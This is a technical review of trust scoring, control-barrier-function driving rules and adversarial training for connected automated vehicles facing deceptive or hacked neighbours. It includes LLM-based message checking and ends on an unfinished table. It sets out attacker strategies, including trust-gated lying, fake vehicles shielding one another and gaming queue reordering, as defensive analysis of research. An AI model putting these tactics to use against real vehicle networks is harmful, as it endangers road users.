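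IPEK was slower than the beta system partly because it requires three low scores at 50-second intervals. In one test, requiring only one low score cut the average delay from 251 to 137 seconds but raised false positives from 7.8% to 21.4%. During the development of CREST, updating scores more often when the threat seemed high lowered F1 and increased false revocations.

The simulations assumed reliable radio, a trustworthy central authority and a single permanent identity for each vehicle. The last assumption matters a great deal because real vehicles change certificates to protect their privacy, and an authority could keep a vehicle's record only by linking those certificates.

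### Checking what a vehicle should have seen

When vehicles share sensor data, a receiver can check whether the sender should have been able to see what it reports or omits. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a trust estimator, MATE, that does this for vehicles and roadside sensors sending their tracked objects to a central computer. MATE keeps a separate beta distribution for the trust in each participant and each object.

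Each participant uses its lidar data to estimate which areas it can see, tracing rays until they meet an obstacle. Earlier schemes often assumed a circular field of view, which would penalise a car for missing a pedestrian behind a truck. MATE ignores such omissions. If a participant reports an object that the group is tracking, trust in the object rises, and it rises more if the participant is trusted. If the participant should see the object but doesn't report it, trust in the object falls.

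When a participant fails to report an object, the effect on its trust score depends on the object's own score. Missing a pedestrian with a trust of 0.9 gives the participant evidence worth only 0.1, while leaving out an object with a trust of 0.2, which is probably invented, gives it 0.8. MATE can also weight bad evidence more heavily than good and gradually return old scores towards their starting values. When it combines the participants' estimates of an object's position, it gives less weight to estimates from participants with low trust.

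Hallyburton and Pajic report that, in simulated intersections with four participants, trust-weighted fusion removed 94% of the tracking error caused by attacks, and MATE identified compromised participants with nearly 90% accuracy. They added the attacks to recorded scenes, so no vehicle reacted to a false object. The attackers falsified detections but not their fields of view. Since each participant supplies its own estimate of what it can see, an attacker could try to hide a pedestrian by reporting that its view was blocked. Liu and colleagues showed with TrustFlip that disagreement among honest participants can also mislead MATE.

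Hallyburton and Pajic suggest giving some participants, such as secure roadside sensors, high trust from the start so that they can outweigh a majority of unknown vehicles. This could help with IPEK's one-third limit, since the sensors provide evidence that doesn't come from the colluders. However, anyone who compromised such a sensor would gain its influence.

### Checking messages in natural language

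Some experimental vehicles describe the scene and their intentions to each other in ordinary sentences, which a multimodal language model interprets. *SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defends this kind of communication with three language-model checks. The first looks for harmful content or malicious intent. The second converts phrases such as "on the left" to the receiver's viewpoint and compares the message with what the receiver sees. The third looks for contradictions with other vehicles' messages, the receiver's own observations and the sender's previous message.

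Each check gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and SafeCoop rejects the sender's messages if the average is above 2.5. A message can therefore get through even if one check gives the maximum of 5, because scores of 1 from the other two bring the average down to 2.33.

Gao and colleagues tested SafeCoop in 32 driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator, each with four connected vehicles that reacted to the messages. The table shows the driving score, which combines progress and safety (higher is better).

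| Condition | Without defence | With SafeCoop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation, no attack | 55.9 | – |
| No cooperation, no attack | 34.7 | – |
| False content | 30.3 | 51.3 |
| False content from several forged identities | 35.1 | 52.6 |
| Delayed or replayed messages | 42.3 | 46.3 |

Undefended vehicles that received false content drove worse than vehicles that did not cooperate at all. Vehicles using SafeCoop kept most of the benefit of cooperation when attacked. The main comparison did not test SafeCoop without an attack, so it does not show how much driving suffers when the defence rejects honest messages by mistake.

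With GPT-4.1 running the checks, detection F1 was 67.32% for false content from forged identities but only 33.43% for delayed or replayed messages. An old message can be plausible, and the models were poor at detecting that it was out of date. Performance also depended heavily on the model. Against forged identities, F1 was 14.48% with GPT-4.1-mini and 74.65% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are all 2025 models, so newer ones may well do better.

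Speed was the larger obstacle. A full set of checks took between 0.7 and 3.1 seconds, while Gao and colleagues put the real-time requirement at 20 to 500 milliseconds. The simulator paused until every model had produced its output, so the driving scores do not reflect this delay. A car at 30 m/s would travel 21 metres during even the fastest set of checks.

### Waiting for better evidence

CREST, which Abasıkeleş-Turgut built on top of IPEK's trust scores, lets a vehicle that has one weak report about a hazard wait before deciding. The vehicle begins to decide 325 metres from the reported hazard and can see it at 250 metres. At 15 m/s, this gives it about five seconds to collect more reports.

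Each report's weight is the sender's trust score multiplied by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how close the sender was to the hazard and one for how recent the report is. This weight is the report's mass for "hazard" or "no hazard", and the remaining mass is assigned to uncertainty. The vehicle combines the reports by Yager's rule and subtracts the mass for "no hazard" from the mass for "hazard". It decides that the hazard is real if the difference is at least a threshold τ, decides that there is no hazard if the difference is at most −τ, and otherwise waits.

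Abasıkeleş-Turgut proved that adding one report shifts the margin by at most the report's weight. To turn a correct firm decision into a wrong one, attackers must move the margin from τ or more to −τ or less, so their weights must add up to at least 2τ. With τ = 0.5, this takes at least five attackers of weight 0.2. A report's weight cannot exceed its sender's trust score, so lowering the attackers' scores increases the number of attackers needed. A rule that always decides at once has τ = 0 and lacks this protection.

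The simulations used τ = 0.10, which guarantees much less. A single attacker of weight 0.2 could reverse a correct decision that had only just passed the threshold. The bound also doesn't protect a vehicle that has no honest reports. If the first report it receives is false and has a weight of at least 0.10, the vehicle makes a firm decision based on that report alone. CREST doesn't revisit firm decisions while the hazard remains in the same state. A higher threshold would prevent this but would also make honest warnings slower to take effect. With τ = 0.5, a vehicle would need four agreeing reports of weight 0.2.

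A vehicle that is still unsure when it reaches the hazard can keep to its route, act on whichever side has more evidence (the best guess), or take a detour to be safe.

The main test covered fourteen attacks at five different proportions of attackers, plus a case without attackers. Eight of the attacks came from the IPEK study. In the others, attackers invented hazards, lied about their positions, or lied only while their trust scores were high enough. The table compares CREST with TCEMD and HTEMD, another scheme for emergency messages. Decision error is the share of wrong firm decisions among vehicles that had at least one report.

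| | CREST | HTEMD | TCEMD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision error | 0.051 | 0.162 | 0.106 |
| Real hazards without a detour, unsure vehicles keep going | 0.142 | 0.210 | 0.135 |
| Real hazards without a detour, best guess | 0.100 | 0.210 | 0.135 |
| Unnecessary detours, best guess | 0.083 | 0.107 | 0.133 |

Decision error makes CREST look better than it is, because a vehicle that stays unsure is never counted as wrong. When unsure vehicles kept going, CREST missed slightly more hazards than TCEMD. When they acted on their best guess instead, CREST missed fewer hazards and caused fewer unnecessary detours than both competing methods.

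HTEMD is a weak baseline in this test. Abasıkeleş-Turgut's version follows the published equations, but it revoked hardly any attackers and did not reproduce the low attacker scores in the original paper. The fairest test of waiting compared two versions of CREST with the same trust scores, one of which had to decide immediately. Waiting reduced decision error from 0.072 to 0.047 and, with the best guess, also reduced missed hazards and unnecessary detours. Better trust scores probably explain much of CREST's remaining lead over the other schemes.

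Trust-gated attackers, which lie only while their scores are safely high, greatly reduced detection but had little effect on average decisions. With 25% attackers that falsified only reports, the gate lowered F1 from 0.964 to 0.618. When they also gave false ratings, it lowered F1 from 0.951 to 0.560. With the wider safety margin, F1 fell to 0.427 and 0.365, respectively. Average decision error stayed at or below 0.036 throughout. An operator who looked only at average decisions would hardly notice the attack, even though revocations alone would suggest that CREST was failing.

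Attackers that lied about their positions exploited the extra weight that CREST gives to reports from near the hazard. At 25% attackers, CREST with the best guess missed 12.7% of hazards, compared with 11.6% for TCEMD, which ignores distance. An optional check compares the sender's claimed distance with an estimate from the strength of its radio signal, but it reduced decision error only from 0.087 to 0.082. The check rejects a claimed distance only if it is more than twice the estimate. A version that also penalised the sender caused false revocations, because noise in the distance estimates made honest senders look dishonest.

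### A vehicle with a perfect record

No estimator can recognise an attacker that has so far behaved well. Until its first harmful act, the attacker has the same record as an equally well-behaved honest vehicle, so any rule that calculates trust from the record must give both the same score. More observation does not help, because each good act is equally likely from either vehicle and, by Bayes' rule, leaves the odds between them unchanged. If there was one such attacker for every thousand honest vehicles at the start, the odds are still one to a thousand after 500 good acts.

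Trust scores are useful because good conduct makes it less likely that a vehicle is faulty or lies regularly. But the beta formula assumes that a vehicle's rate of good conduct is fixed and that its past acts are a fair sample of its future ones. An attacker that waits for a particular merge breaks that assumption. Heavy penalties and forgetting take effect only after it has attacked. A witness can lower its own score for the attacker at once, but even IPEK's quickest setting took an average of 137 seconds to revoke an attacker, and a merge takes only a few seconds.

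## Driving rules that stay safe when trust is misplaced

A trust score cannot reveal an attack in advance, so a scheme also needs driving rules that limit the harm a wrongly trusted vehicle can do. If a merging CAV always keeps enough room to stop, it loses only a few seconds when another vehicle doesn't do what it promised. The drawback is that the CAV must keep the same room from honest vehicles.

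### Turning a safe gap into a limit on acceleration

Much of this work uses intersections without traffic lights. *LIDSA* (2026), a scheme for these intersections, traces the idea to a protocol by Dresner and Stone. In that protocol, a central computer reserves a slot of space and time for each vehicle, usually first come, first served. In the 2023 trust-based design by Ahmad and colleagues, the roadside unit manages the queue, but each CAV chooses its own acceleration, balancing travel time against energy use.

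The simulated intersection has eight entry lanes and 24 merging points, where paths meet. A CAV travelling at speed v must stay at least 1.8v + 3.78 metres behind the vehicle ahead, which is about 40 metres at 20 m/s. It must also keep that distance from the vehicle that passes a merging point just before it.

A minimum distance does not tell a car when to start braking. A control barrier function (CBF) does this by converting the rule into a limit on acceleration. Let b be the spare gap, meaning the room that a car has beyond the minimum:

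b = x_p − x − 1.8v − 3.78

Here x and x_p are the positions of the car and the vehicle ahead. The CBF lets b shrink by at most κb per second, where κ is a positive constant. As the spare gap runs out, the permitted rate of shrinkage falls to zero, so b never becomes negative. If v_p is the speed of the vehicle ahead and u is the car's acceleration, b changes at the rate v_p − v − 1.8u. The requirement is therefore

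u ≤ (v_p − v + κb) / 1.8

The CAV calculates one such limit for each vehicle it must guard against, then chooses the acceleration within all these limits that is closest to the one it would otherwise use.

κ determines how late a car may brake. The table, calculated from the formula, shows a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 30 m/s, the top speed in the simulations, and brakes only as much as the CBF requires.

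| κ (per second) | Distance at which braking starts | Hardest braking required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 358 m | 2.1 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 118 m | 5.8 m/s² |
| 1.0 | 88 m | 8.0 m/s² |

The simulated cars cannot brake harder than 5.9 m/s². With κ = 1, the limit requires only gentle braking at first, but later requires harder braking than the car can manage. From that point, no acceleration the car can achieve satisfies the rule, and the guarantee no longer holds. Full braking from the start would have stopped the car in 76 metres.

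In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) added different safety filters to ten badly trained driving policies that collided 1.39 times per kilometre without a filter. The filters change a policy's chosen action as little as possible to satisfy a control barrier function (CBF). Five filters that looked only one step ahead still allowed between 0.25 and 1.22 collisions per kilometre. These figures include hitting the edge of the lane and count a crash between two vehicles twice. Every collision followed a moment when the filter could find no action that satisfied the CBF.

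Their own filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle took its next action and then braked to a stop along its route. It permits an action only if the prediction shows no collisions, so braking is always available as a fallback. With this filter, the policies had no collisions, and 1.20 vehicles reached their exits per second instead of 0.87.

However, the proof requires every vehicle to cooperate and to share its true state without delay. Each pair of vehicles divides the spare room between their predicted stopping paths, and a deceptive vehicle could take more than its share. To cover that case, the prediction would have to allow for the other vehicle accelerating when it should brake, and the vehicles would have to keep larger gaps.

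A CBF also assumes that the car carries out the acceleration its controller commands. *Event-Driven Safe and Resilient Control of Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker that adds a rapidly growing error to that command during a lane change. The formula then no longer describes the car's actual motion, so satisfying it no longer keeps the car safe. The paper's controller estimates the error from the car's deviation from its desired speed and subtracts the estimate from the command. In simulations, the cars avoided collisions. This method protects a car that has been hacked but does not address deception by neighbouring cars.

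### Guarding against the vehicle behind the lie

Ahmad and colleagues use their trust-based search of the queue to stop a fake vehicle from leading a CAV into the real car ahead. The CAV guards against every vehicle ahead of it up to the first one with a trust score of at least 0.9.

The score comes from four checks at each update. A vehicle earns 0.6 units of good evidence for each check it passes, but the penalties for failing differ enormously:

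- 1,000 if the vehicles that should be able to see it are not exactly the ones that report seeing it
- 100 if its starting position is inconsistent
- 50 if its reported motion is physically impossible
- 1 if it breaks a rule of the intersection, such as a minimum gap.

In the simulations, a fake vehicle tried to make real vehicles collide, either from behind or at a merging point. It broke the minimum gap between them in both cases, but only when the search was not used.

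The search works partly because the gaps add up. When a fake vehicle first breaks its own gap rule, an obedient CAV behind it is still two full gaps from the next real car, or about 80 metres if both are moving at 20 m/s. For the same reason, guarding against the vehicle two ahead should take little extra room as long as the one directly ahead obeys the rules. A simpler design could therefore have each CAV guard against every vehicle ahead all the time, without any trust score. This would mean sending and processing more data, but the protection would not depend on how quickly a score falls. Ahmad and colleagues do not compare their scheme with this alternative.

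### Does the safety theorem hold for the published settings?

Ahmad and colleagues prove that their search prevents collisions caused by adversaries. The proof requires a trusted vehicle's score to fall below 0.9 at the first update after it breaks a rule. Whether it does depends on the numbers, so the following check applies the published formula.

With good evidence R, bad evidence P and a constant h for prior ignorance, the score R/(R + P + h) drops below 0.9 when P + h is greater than R/9. Passing all four checks earns 2.4 units per update, while older evidence shrinks by a forgetting factor g each time, so R can never exceed 2.4/(1 − g). If h is ignored, a single penalty is certain to suffice only if it is greater than

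2.4 / (9(1 − g)) = 0.267 / (1 − g)

A penalty of 50 passes this test for any g up to about 0.995. The penalty of 1 for breaking a rule passes only if g is below about 0.73, which means forgetting more than a quarter of the evidence at every update. (The limit rises to 0.75 if the vehicle also earns nothing for the check it failed.)

A larger h could make up the difference, but a vehicle with a perfect record can reach 0.9 only if h is at most 0.267/(1 − g). With g = 0.9, h would have to be between 1.67 and 2.67. With g = 0.99, it would have to be between 25.7 and 26.7, a very narrow range. The paper's simulation section gives neither g nor h, so a reader cannot tell whether the simulated scheme met the theorem's condition.

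If the vehicle keeps breaking the rule, failing to meet the condition only delays the response. With h = 0 and g = 0.9, the score of a vehicle with the most good evidence possible would fall below 0.9 after three updates. With g = 0.99, it would take 29. The proof assumes updates every few milliseconds, so 29 updates would take a fraction of a second. If the scores changed only as often as vehicles broadcast their positions, ten times a second, the CAV behind would follow the fake vehicle for 2.9 seconds, covering 58 metres at 20 m/s.

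A fake vehicle should fail a stronger check first, because real cars nearby will not report seeing it. But the formula multiplies the penalty for failing this check by the trust scores of all the other vehicles involved, to give untrustworthy witnesses less weight. If one of them has a score of 0.01, a penalty of 1,000 shrinks to 10 or less. An attacker that can register several fake vehicles could make some of them behave badly to shield the one it wants others to trust. The penalty for breaking a gap rule shrinks in the same way if the vehicle ahead has a low score.

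The large penalties can also hurt honest vehicles. If one neighbour's camera misses a car, that car fails the first check. With g = 0.9, h = 0 and fully trusted neighbours, its trust would then take 57 updates to return to 0.9. The harm is mild, since the others would just drive more cautiously around it, but it might also lose its place in the queue.

Three assumptions limit the theorem more than the arithmetic does: the roadside coordinator is honest, an attacker can create only a limited number of fake vehicles, and attackers avoid collisions that involve themselves. Because of the last assumption, the theorem does not cover a driver who agrees to open a gap and then accelerates into the merging car. *SAFE* (2026), which deals with trust in hazard reports, suggests two methods that can relax the first assumption: running several copies of the central computer and requiring them to agree,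 or comparing what different roadside units forward.

### Reordering the queue

Keeping clear of suspicious vehicles prevents crashes but not traffic jams. Ahmad and colleagues therefore let the coordinator change the order in two ways, while respecting the physical order of cars within each lane.

The coordinator can reorder vehicles by trust or by lane. To reorder by trust, it moves vehicles with low scores towards the back when enough approaching vehicles have trust scores of 0.1 or less that are not rising. To reorder by lane, it counts the vehicles stuck behind a slow one in each lane and sets the lane's priority to 1 minus its share of all stuck vehicles. If three vehicles are stuck in one lane and two in another, the lanes' priorities are 0.4 and 0.6, and both go behind the lanes that are still moving. The coordinator must finish reordering at least 80 metres before the nearest merging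 point so that the simulated cars have room to stop, given their top speed and brakes.

With two to eight slow vehicles spread over three lanes, mean travel time was between 270 and about 300 seconds in a first-come, first-served queue, but never more than 74 seconds when the queue was sorted by lane. The approach is only 300 metres long, so the unsorted traffic was moving at walking pace. Much of the gain therefore reflects how severely slow vehicles delay a strict queue. In a separate test of sorting by trust, fake vehicles made up 2 to 15% of traffic, and reordering reduced the real vehicles' average travel time and fuel use.

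Hardware trials of such coordinators are rare. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one with five miniature CAVs and another with four CAVs and a human-driven vehicle, but no vehicle in either trial was deceptive.

The reordering rules also give an attacker new options. The ones below follow from the rules, but Ahmad and colleagues did not test them.

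Sorting by trust gives priority to vehicles that have behaved well. The designers intend this to encourage vehicles to earn trust quickly, but it also benefits an attacker who has kept a clean record. That attacker could register a few fake vehicles that behave badly to trigger the sorting, then overtake honest newcomers whose scores have not yet risen.

Sorting by lane lets one slow vehicle send its whole lane to the back. If no other lane has a slow vehicle, the formula gives the slow vehicle's lane a priority of almost zero. A selfish driver could place a slow fake vehicle in a competing lane to get through sooner, but this would do less harm than placing one in an ordinary queue. A designer could make this attack harder by requiring a camera or another vehicle to confirm the slow vehicle before the system lowers the lane's priority.

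Some merging schemes have no queue to manipulate. *Energy-efficient Merging of Connected and Automated Vehicles using Control Barrier Functions* (Rajakumar Deshpande and Jankovic, 2025) describes one in which the passing order emerges from the vehicles' movements as each obeys its CBFs. In the paper's simulations, traffic flowed better and used less energy than under first-in, first-out merging. An attacker could not claim a place in the order by radio, but it might still make cautious vehicles give way by driving aggressively.

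### Noise and small lies

The 2023 scheme assumes reported positions and speeds are accurate when it calculates a gap. In *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2024) allow for errors up to a fixed bound, whether they come from noisy sensors or from an attacker who keeps false reports close enough to the truth to escape detection. If every position could be wrong by up to e metres and every speed by up to e m/s, the spare gap shrinks by 3.8e in the worst case, with 2e from the two positions and 1.8e from the speed. An error bound of 1 therefore requires 3.8 metres of extra distance.

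The newer design also uses each car's own sensors and gives newcomers a trust score of zero. A CAV recalculates its acceleration only when a position, speed or trust score has changed by more than a set amount, and each calculation has to remain safe for any smaller change. Vehicles therefore need fewer messages, so an attacker has fewer to tamper with.

When the attacker combined a fake vehicle with small false readings, two cars collided in the simulation under the 2023 scheme but not under the 2024 version. The guarantee holds only for errors within the bound. If a car reports a position 40 metres ahead of its true one, the error exceeds any reasonable bound, so the other cars must detect it with their own sensors or through the trust checks.

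In this version, the designers also suggest using trust in the CBF by replacing κ with a constant multiplied by the other vehicle's trust score, so a CAV approaches a trusted vehicle faster than an unknown one. At a score of zero, the CAV must not let the spare gap shrink at all. A CAV doing 20 m/s behind a newcomer doing 15 m/s would have to brake at 2.8 m/s² even if the newcomer were 200 metres ahead. This is very cautious and would be a considerable nuisance if scores rose slowly.

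In simulations with 30 vehicles arriving at a rate of 400 an hour, mean travel time was 22.2 to 25.0 (presumably seconds) when the CBF used trust and 27.6 to 30.1 when it did not, depending on how much weight the vehicles gave to saving time. Fuel use was 4 to 6% lower with trust. However, the version without trust had a fixed κ of 0.1, and the paper does not give the constant used in the version with trust. Some of the gain may come from a larger κ, which a designer could set without measuring trust.

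The 2024 version also replaces the earlier method for handling suspected fakes. If a vehicle's score stays below 0.9 without rising for a set period, the coordinator starts moving it to the back of the queue. The cars behind may drive through its supposed position only if their own sensors detect nothing there. In the simulations, this brought travel times almost back to their level without an attack.

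It also protects a real vehicle that the coordinator has mistaken for a fake, if the other cars can see it. Ahmad and colleagues tested such mistakes with onboard vision that was 85 to 95% accurate, running 100 simulations per scenario. Between 95 and 99.96% of the runs had no collision between real cars. A collision in up to one run in twenty is a poor result if the trust score is often wrong in this way. The designers call the scheme provably safe, but their proof assumes that a car never overlooks a real vehicle in its path.

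### Keeping the brakes out of reach of the trust score

The idea of adjusting κ by trust comes from robotics. Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou (2022), in *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, wanted robots to escape neighbours that were chasing them without making large detours around those that were merely indifferent. A robot rates each neighbour by how it moves, not by what it reports. The score, from −1 to 1, depends on how much room the neighbour's movement leaves and on whether the neighbour turns away from its expected path to leave more. A positive score gradually raises κ and a negative one lowers it.

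In a simulation, three cooperative robots moved among two that ignored everyone and one that chased a member of the group. The robots with adjustable κ reached their targets, while robots with a fixed κ drifted off their paths and failed. Even the chaser had a positive score at first, because the starting κ was so cautious that the chaser's approach still left plenty of room.

The proof assumes that every robot measures the others perfectly, and the basic safety result also assumes unlimited acceleration and braking, but neither assumption holds for a car. As the braking table shows, raising κ lets a car approach faster but may later require more braking than it can deliver. A deceptive vehicle could behave well until κ is that high, then stop suddenly.

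Trust should change κ only within the range where the brakes can still stop the car in time. In the example of the stationary vehicle, this means keeping κ at or below about 0.5, whatever the trust score. An undeserved score could then cause hard braking, but the car would still be able to stop. The right ceiling depends on speed, road surface and how often the controller updates. A ceiling does not help if the controller has a false position for the other vehicle.

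### Deception as a strategy

CBFs keep vehicles apart but do not determine which should yield when a vehicle may be lying to get priority, and game theory offers a way to decide. *TGLD* (2025), a lane-changing scheme for mixed traffic, groups vehicles into coalitions and estimates trust from recent encounters and long-term driving style. It varies how far a vehicle cooperates with human drivers, but two automated vehicles always play a fully cooperative game. A deceptive automated vehicle would therefore get cooperation from other automated vehicles however it had behaved before.

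*Decision-Making under Deception at Intersections* (2026) models drivers as rational players who lie when they benefit from it. Its Bayesian game, in which players act on the probabilities of what others may be hiding, adds penalties for lost time, discomfort and danger that depend on how likely deception is. In simulations, vehicles that chose the best response to each other's strategies were less affected by deception than vehicles with fixed yielding rules.

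*Strategic Coalition-Based Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles Under Deceptive Behaviour at Intersections* (Banaie Heravan, Babaei and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to several vehicles. It groups vehicles by their direction and by which paths conflict to keep the calculation manageable, but still works out the result for each vehicle. As deception became more likely, the best decision switched abruptly.

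For example, suppose going first saves two seconds if the other vehicle yields as promised, but causes a dangerous conflict, counted as a loss of 198 seconds, if the other vehicle does not yield. Going first is better on average only when the chance of a false promise is below 1%. A fixed rule to go first would therefore be right if that chance were 0.5%, but wrong if it were 2%.

In a four-vehicle scenario, Banaie Heravan and colleagues found that fixed rules led to longer delays or more conflicting moves as deception increased. Their group-based method remained stable and produced far fewer unsafe simultaneous movements than when vehicles decided independently. But it did not rule out such movements, so a vehicle using it would still need a separate safety rule. The model also covers only self-interested deceivers, not saboteurs.

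### The delay that caution causes

Once a car can always stop, extra caution may only add delay. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the filter had a setting similar to κ, which limited how quickly a vehicle could use up its safety margin. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced throughput by 15%, from 1.20 to 1.02 vehicles a second, but there were no collisions at either setting.

Vehicles lose more time by not relying on others to brake. Xu and colleagues replaced 1,264 human-driven vehicles, recorded at a German roundabout, with simulated CAVs that entered at the same times and speeds. The CAVs had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating vehicle that was 1.39 seconds away, while human drivers had the same chance at 3.89 seconds. The median travel time was 10.3 seconds for the CAVs and 12.0 seconds for the humans, and none of the CAVs collided.

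In one case, a CAV entered just ahead of a circulating vehicle, which had to slow from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. The manoeuvre was safe because the circulating vehicle had the same filter and was certain to brake. A deceptive vehicle could have reported its position and speed truthfully and then not braked. A CAV that cannot rule this out has to wait for a longer gap, as human drivers do, and loses much of the 1.7 seconds it would have saved.

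## Training driving policies against adversaries

A CAV that always waits for a longer gap loses time because it treats every neighbour as potentially deceptive. A learned policy might lose less time if it had met deceptive vehicles during training and learned which situations they can exploit. Trust-MARL suggests adversarial training, in which a policy is trained against an opponent, or against perturbations, chosen to make it fail. Researchers have trained driving policies this way for several years, but rarely policies that use trust scores. All the results below come from simulation.

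### The min-max problem

The usual objective is

max over π, min over α in A, of E[ Σ_t γ^t · r_t ]

Here π is the driving policy, α is the attacker's policy, and r_t is the driver's reward at step t. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over many simulated trips. The attacker picks the most harmful policy in the set A, and the driving policy is trained to do as well as possible against that choice. The set A defines the attack budget, which limits what the attacker may change, by how much and how often. A driving policy that solves this problem may still fail against an attack outside those limits.

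This version is a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the driver loses. It can produce an attacker that only slows the driver down instead of causing crashes. In two of the studies below, a car's reward at each step is its speed divided by its top speed, minus 1 if it collides. Standing still for one step instead of driving at top speed therefore reduces the reward by as much as the collision penalty, although a crash may also deprive the car of later rewards. To keep the attacker from merely slowing the car down, both studies reward it only for collisions.

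No computer can search every possible attacker, so training usually alternates between the two sides:

1. Train the driving policy in ordinary traffic until it drives well.
2. Freeze the driving policy and train an attacker against it. To the attacker, the frozen policy is just part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning works. *VCAT* (2024) trains its attacker this way.
3. Freeze the attacker and train the driving policy on a mixture of attacked and normal driving.
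4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, so that the attacker can look for weaknesses in the new policy.
5. Train a fresh attacker against the finished policy, then measure performance with and without it.

Three kinds of opponent are common, and they represent different threats.

| Opponent | What it changes | Closest real threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation attacker | What a car perceives of everything around it | Hacked or faulty sensors |
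| Message attacker | What a vehicle tells the others | A vehicle that misreports |
| Hostile driver | Its own movements | A vehicle that breaks an agreement |

A vehicle that exploits trust resembles the message attacker when it lies and the hostile driver when it closes a gap it agreed to open. It has little in common with the observation attacker, which driving researchers have studied most thoroughly, because it has no access to another car's sensor data. It also times its attacks according to how much other vehicles trust it, which none of the driving attackers described below learned to do.

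### False messages

Cooperating vehicles can learn during training what to tell each other. Their messages are then lists of numbers from a neural network, with no agreed meaning such as position or speed, so hand-designed plausibility checks have nothing to compare with the road. In 2024, Parada and Angeloudis, in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Networks*, proposed a learned check for such messages, called TrustCommNet. For each neighbour, a vehicle does the following:

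1. It predicts the neighbour's message from the neighbour's position, heading and past behaviour.
2. It compares the prediction with the message it received and converts the discrepancy into a trust score.
3. If the score is below a threshold, it blocks the message and builds a replacement from the prediction and its own observations.

The score depends mainly on the current message, so a good record can't offset an obvious lie as it can under an evidence ratio. However, the prediction requires each car to know where the others are. If a car took those positions from the others' own broadcasts, a false position would distort the prediction too. The prediction also cannot include a pedestrian whom only the sender can see, so an honest but surprising warning might look suspicious.

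Parada and Angeloudis tested the system on a highway, at an intersection and at a lane merge. Every method first learned to complete more than 99% of attack-free trips. The table shows the share of trips completed when the methods first received false messages. IC3Net and MAGIC are earlier methods for learned communication.

| Method | Highway | Intersection | Lane merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
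| IC3Net | 75.5% | 34.0% | 32.5% |
| MAGIC | 90.8% | 52.0% | 84.0% |
| TrustCommNet | 99.3% | 99.0% | 97.6% |

The paper's summary claims 50% less average disruption but does not define disruption or show the calculation. TrustCommNet's success rate, averaged over the three scenarios, was 23 percentage points above MAGIC's and 51 above IC3Net's. TrustCommNet had no prior exposure to the attack, so its advantage came from the message check rather than adversarial training.

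At an intersection with eight cars, TrustCommNet still completed 99.3% of trips when five of the cars were attackers. A voting scheme would fail there because the attackers are the majority. But if cars can cross safely while distrusting most of the messages they receive, they may not have needed the messages much. Parada and Angeloudis report no test in which the cars ignored each other's messages, which would have settled the question.

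The study's main weakness is its attacker. It makes small changes to a message to make other cars more likely to take their worst available action, and attacks only when the policy strongly prefers one action over another. Its stated objective has no term for keeping its trust score high. Parada and Angeloudis say they wanted a simple but effective attack because their focus was the defence. The near-perfect results therefore don't show how well TrustCommNet would perform against an attacker that looked for the most harmful message that could still pass the check.

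They also retrained all three methods under attack. MAGIC recovered slowly in every scenario, but IC3Net failed to recover within 200,000 steps in two of the three scenarios, so exposing a policy to an attack during training does not guarantee that it will learn to resist the attack.

### Perturbed observations

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and Aouf (2025) trained three cooperating cars to cross intersections in the CARLA simulator. The cars share one policy and exchange features extracted from their camera images, so changing one car's image can also mislead its neighbours.

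The attacker follows a formula and does not learn. It alters the image in 20 steps of size 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the car accelerate and steer the wrong way. It leaves five other inputs unchanged, including the car's speed and its distance from the centre of the road.

The training method, R-CCMARL, penalises the policy for choosing different actions for an original image and its altered version. It also trains a network to estimate future collision risk and uses that estimate in a constraint modelled on a CBF. Because the estimate is learned, the constraint doesn't provide the guarantee of a CBF based on known vehicle dynamics. The cars act on the original images while collecting training data, so the data never includes the consequences of acting on altered ones.

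The table averages the three cars' success rates, with 50 trips per condition. MAPPO is a standard multi-agent learning method, and ERNIE is an earlier method for robust training. The "risk only" version estimates risk but is not trained against attacks.

| Scenario and method | No attack | All three cars attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T-junction, MAPPO | 81% | 13% |
| T-junction, risk only | 97% | 52% |
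| T-junction, R-CCMARL | 98% | 84% |
| Crossroads with other traffic, ERNIE | 74% | 24% |
| Crossroads with other traffic, R-CCMARL | 79% | 52% |

The comparison with the risk-only version is the most useful because it shows a large gain under attack with no apparent loss in normal driving. R-CCMARL also limited the harm to neighbouring cars. When the attacker targeted only the second car at the T-junction, the third car's success rate fell from 78% to 40% with MAPPO, but only from 100% to 90% with R-CCMARL. At the crossroads, though, about one trip in five failed even without an attack.

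Two related studies train a single car to turn left across oncoming traffic in SUMO. The car observes its own speed and heading and the motion of the six nearest vehicles. In both studies, the attacker learns which acceleration would lead to a collision, then searches for a small change to the observations that makes the car choose that acceleration. The attacker can change each observed value by at most ε.

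*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei et al., October 2025) lets the attacker act at every step, so it can plan a sequence of small errors that add up to a crash. The paper's method, IGCARL, places two constraints on the driving policy. The attacker's estimate of collision risk must rate the policy's actions as safe when there is no attack, and the policy's actions must stay similar when its observations change slightly. In one example where the correct response was to brake at 5 m/s², a car without the second constraint accelerated at 6 m/s², while a car with it braked.

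The January 2026 method, CARRL, limits the attacker to five of a trip's 30 steps, so the attacker has to learn when to attack as well as how. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) store attacked and normal steps separately and draw each training batch equally from the two. Otherwise the few attacked steps would have little influence on what the policy learns.

The table shows success rates in percent. "Best earlier" is the highest rate among the other methods in the same study.

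| Attack limit ε | IGCARL | Best earlier | CARRL | Best earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
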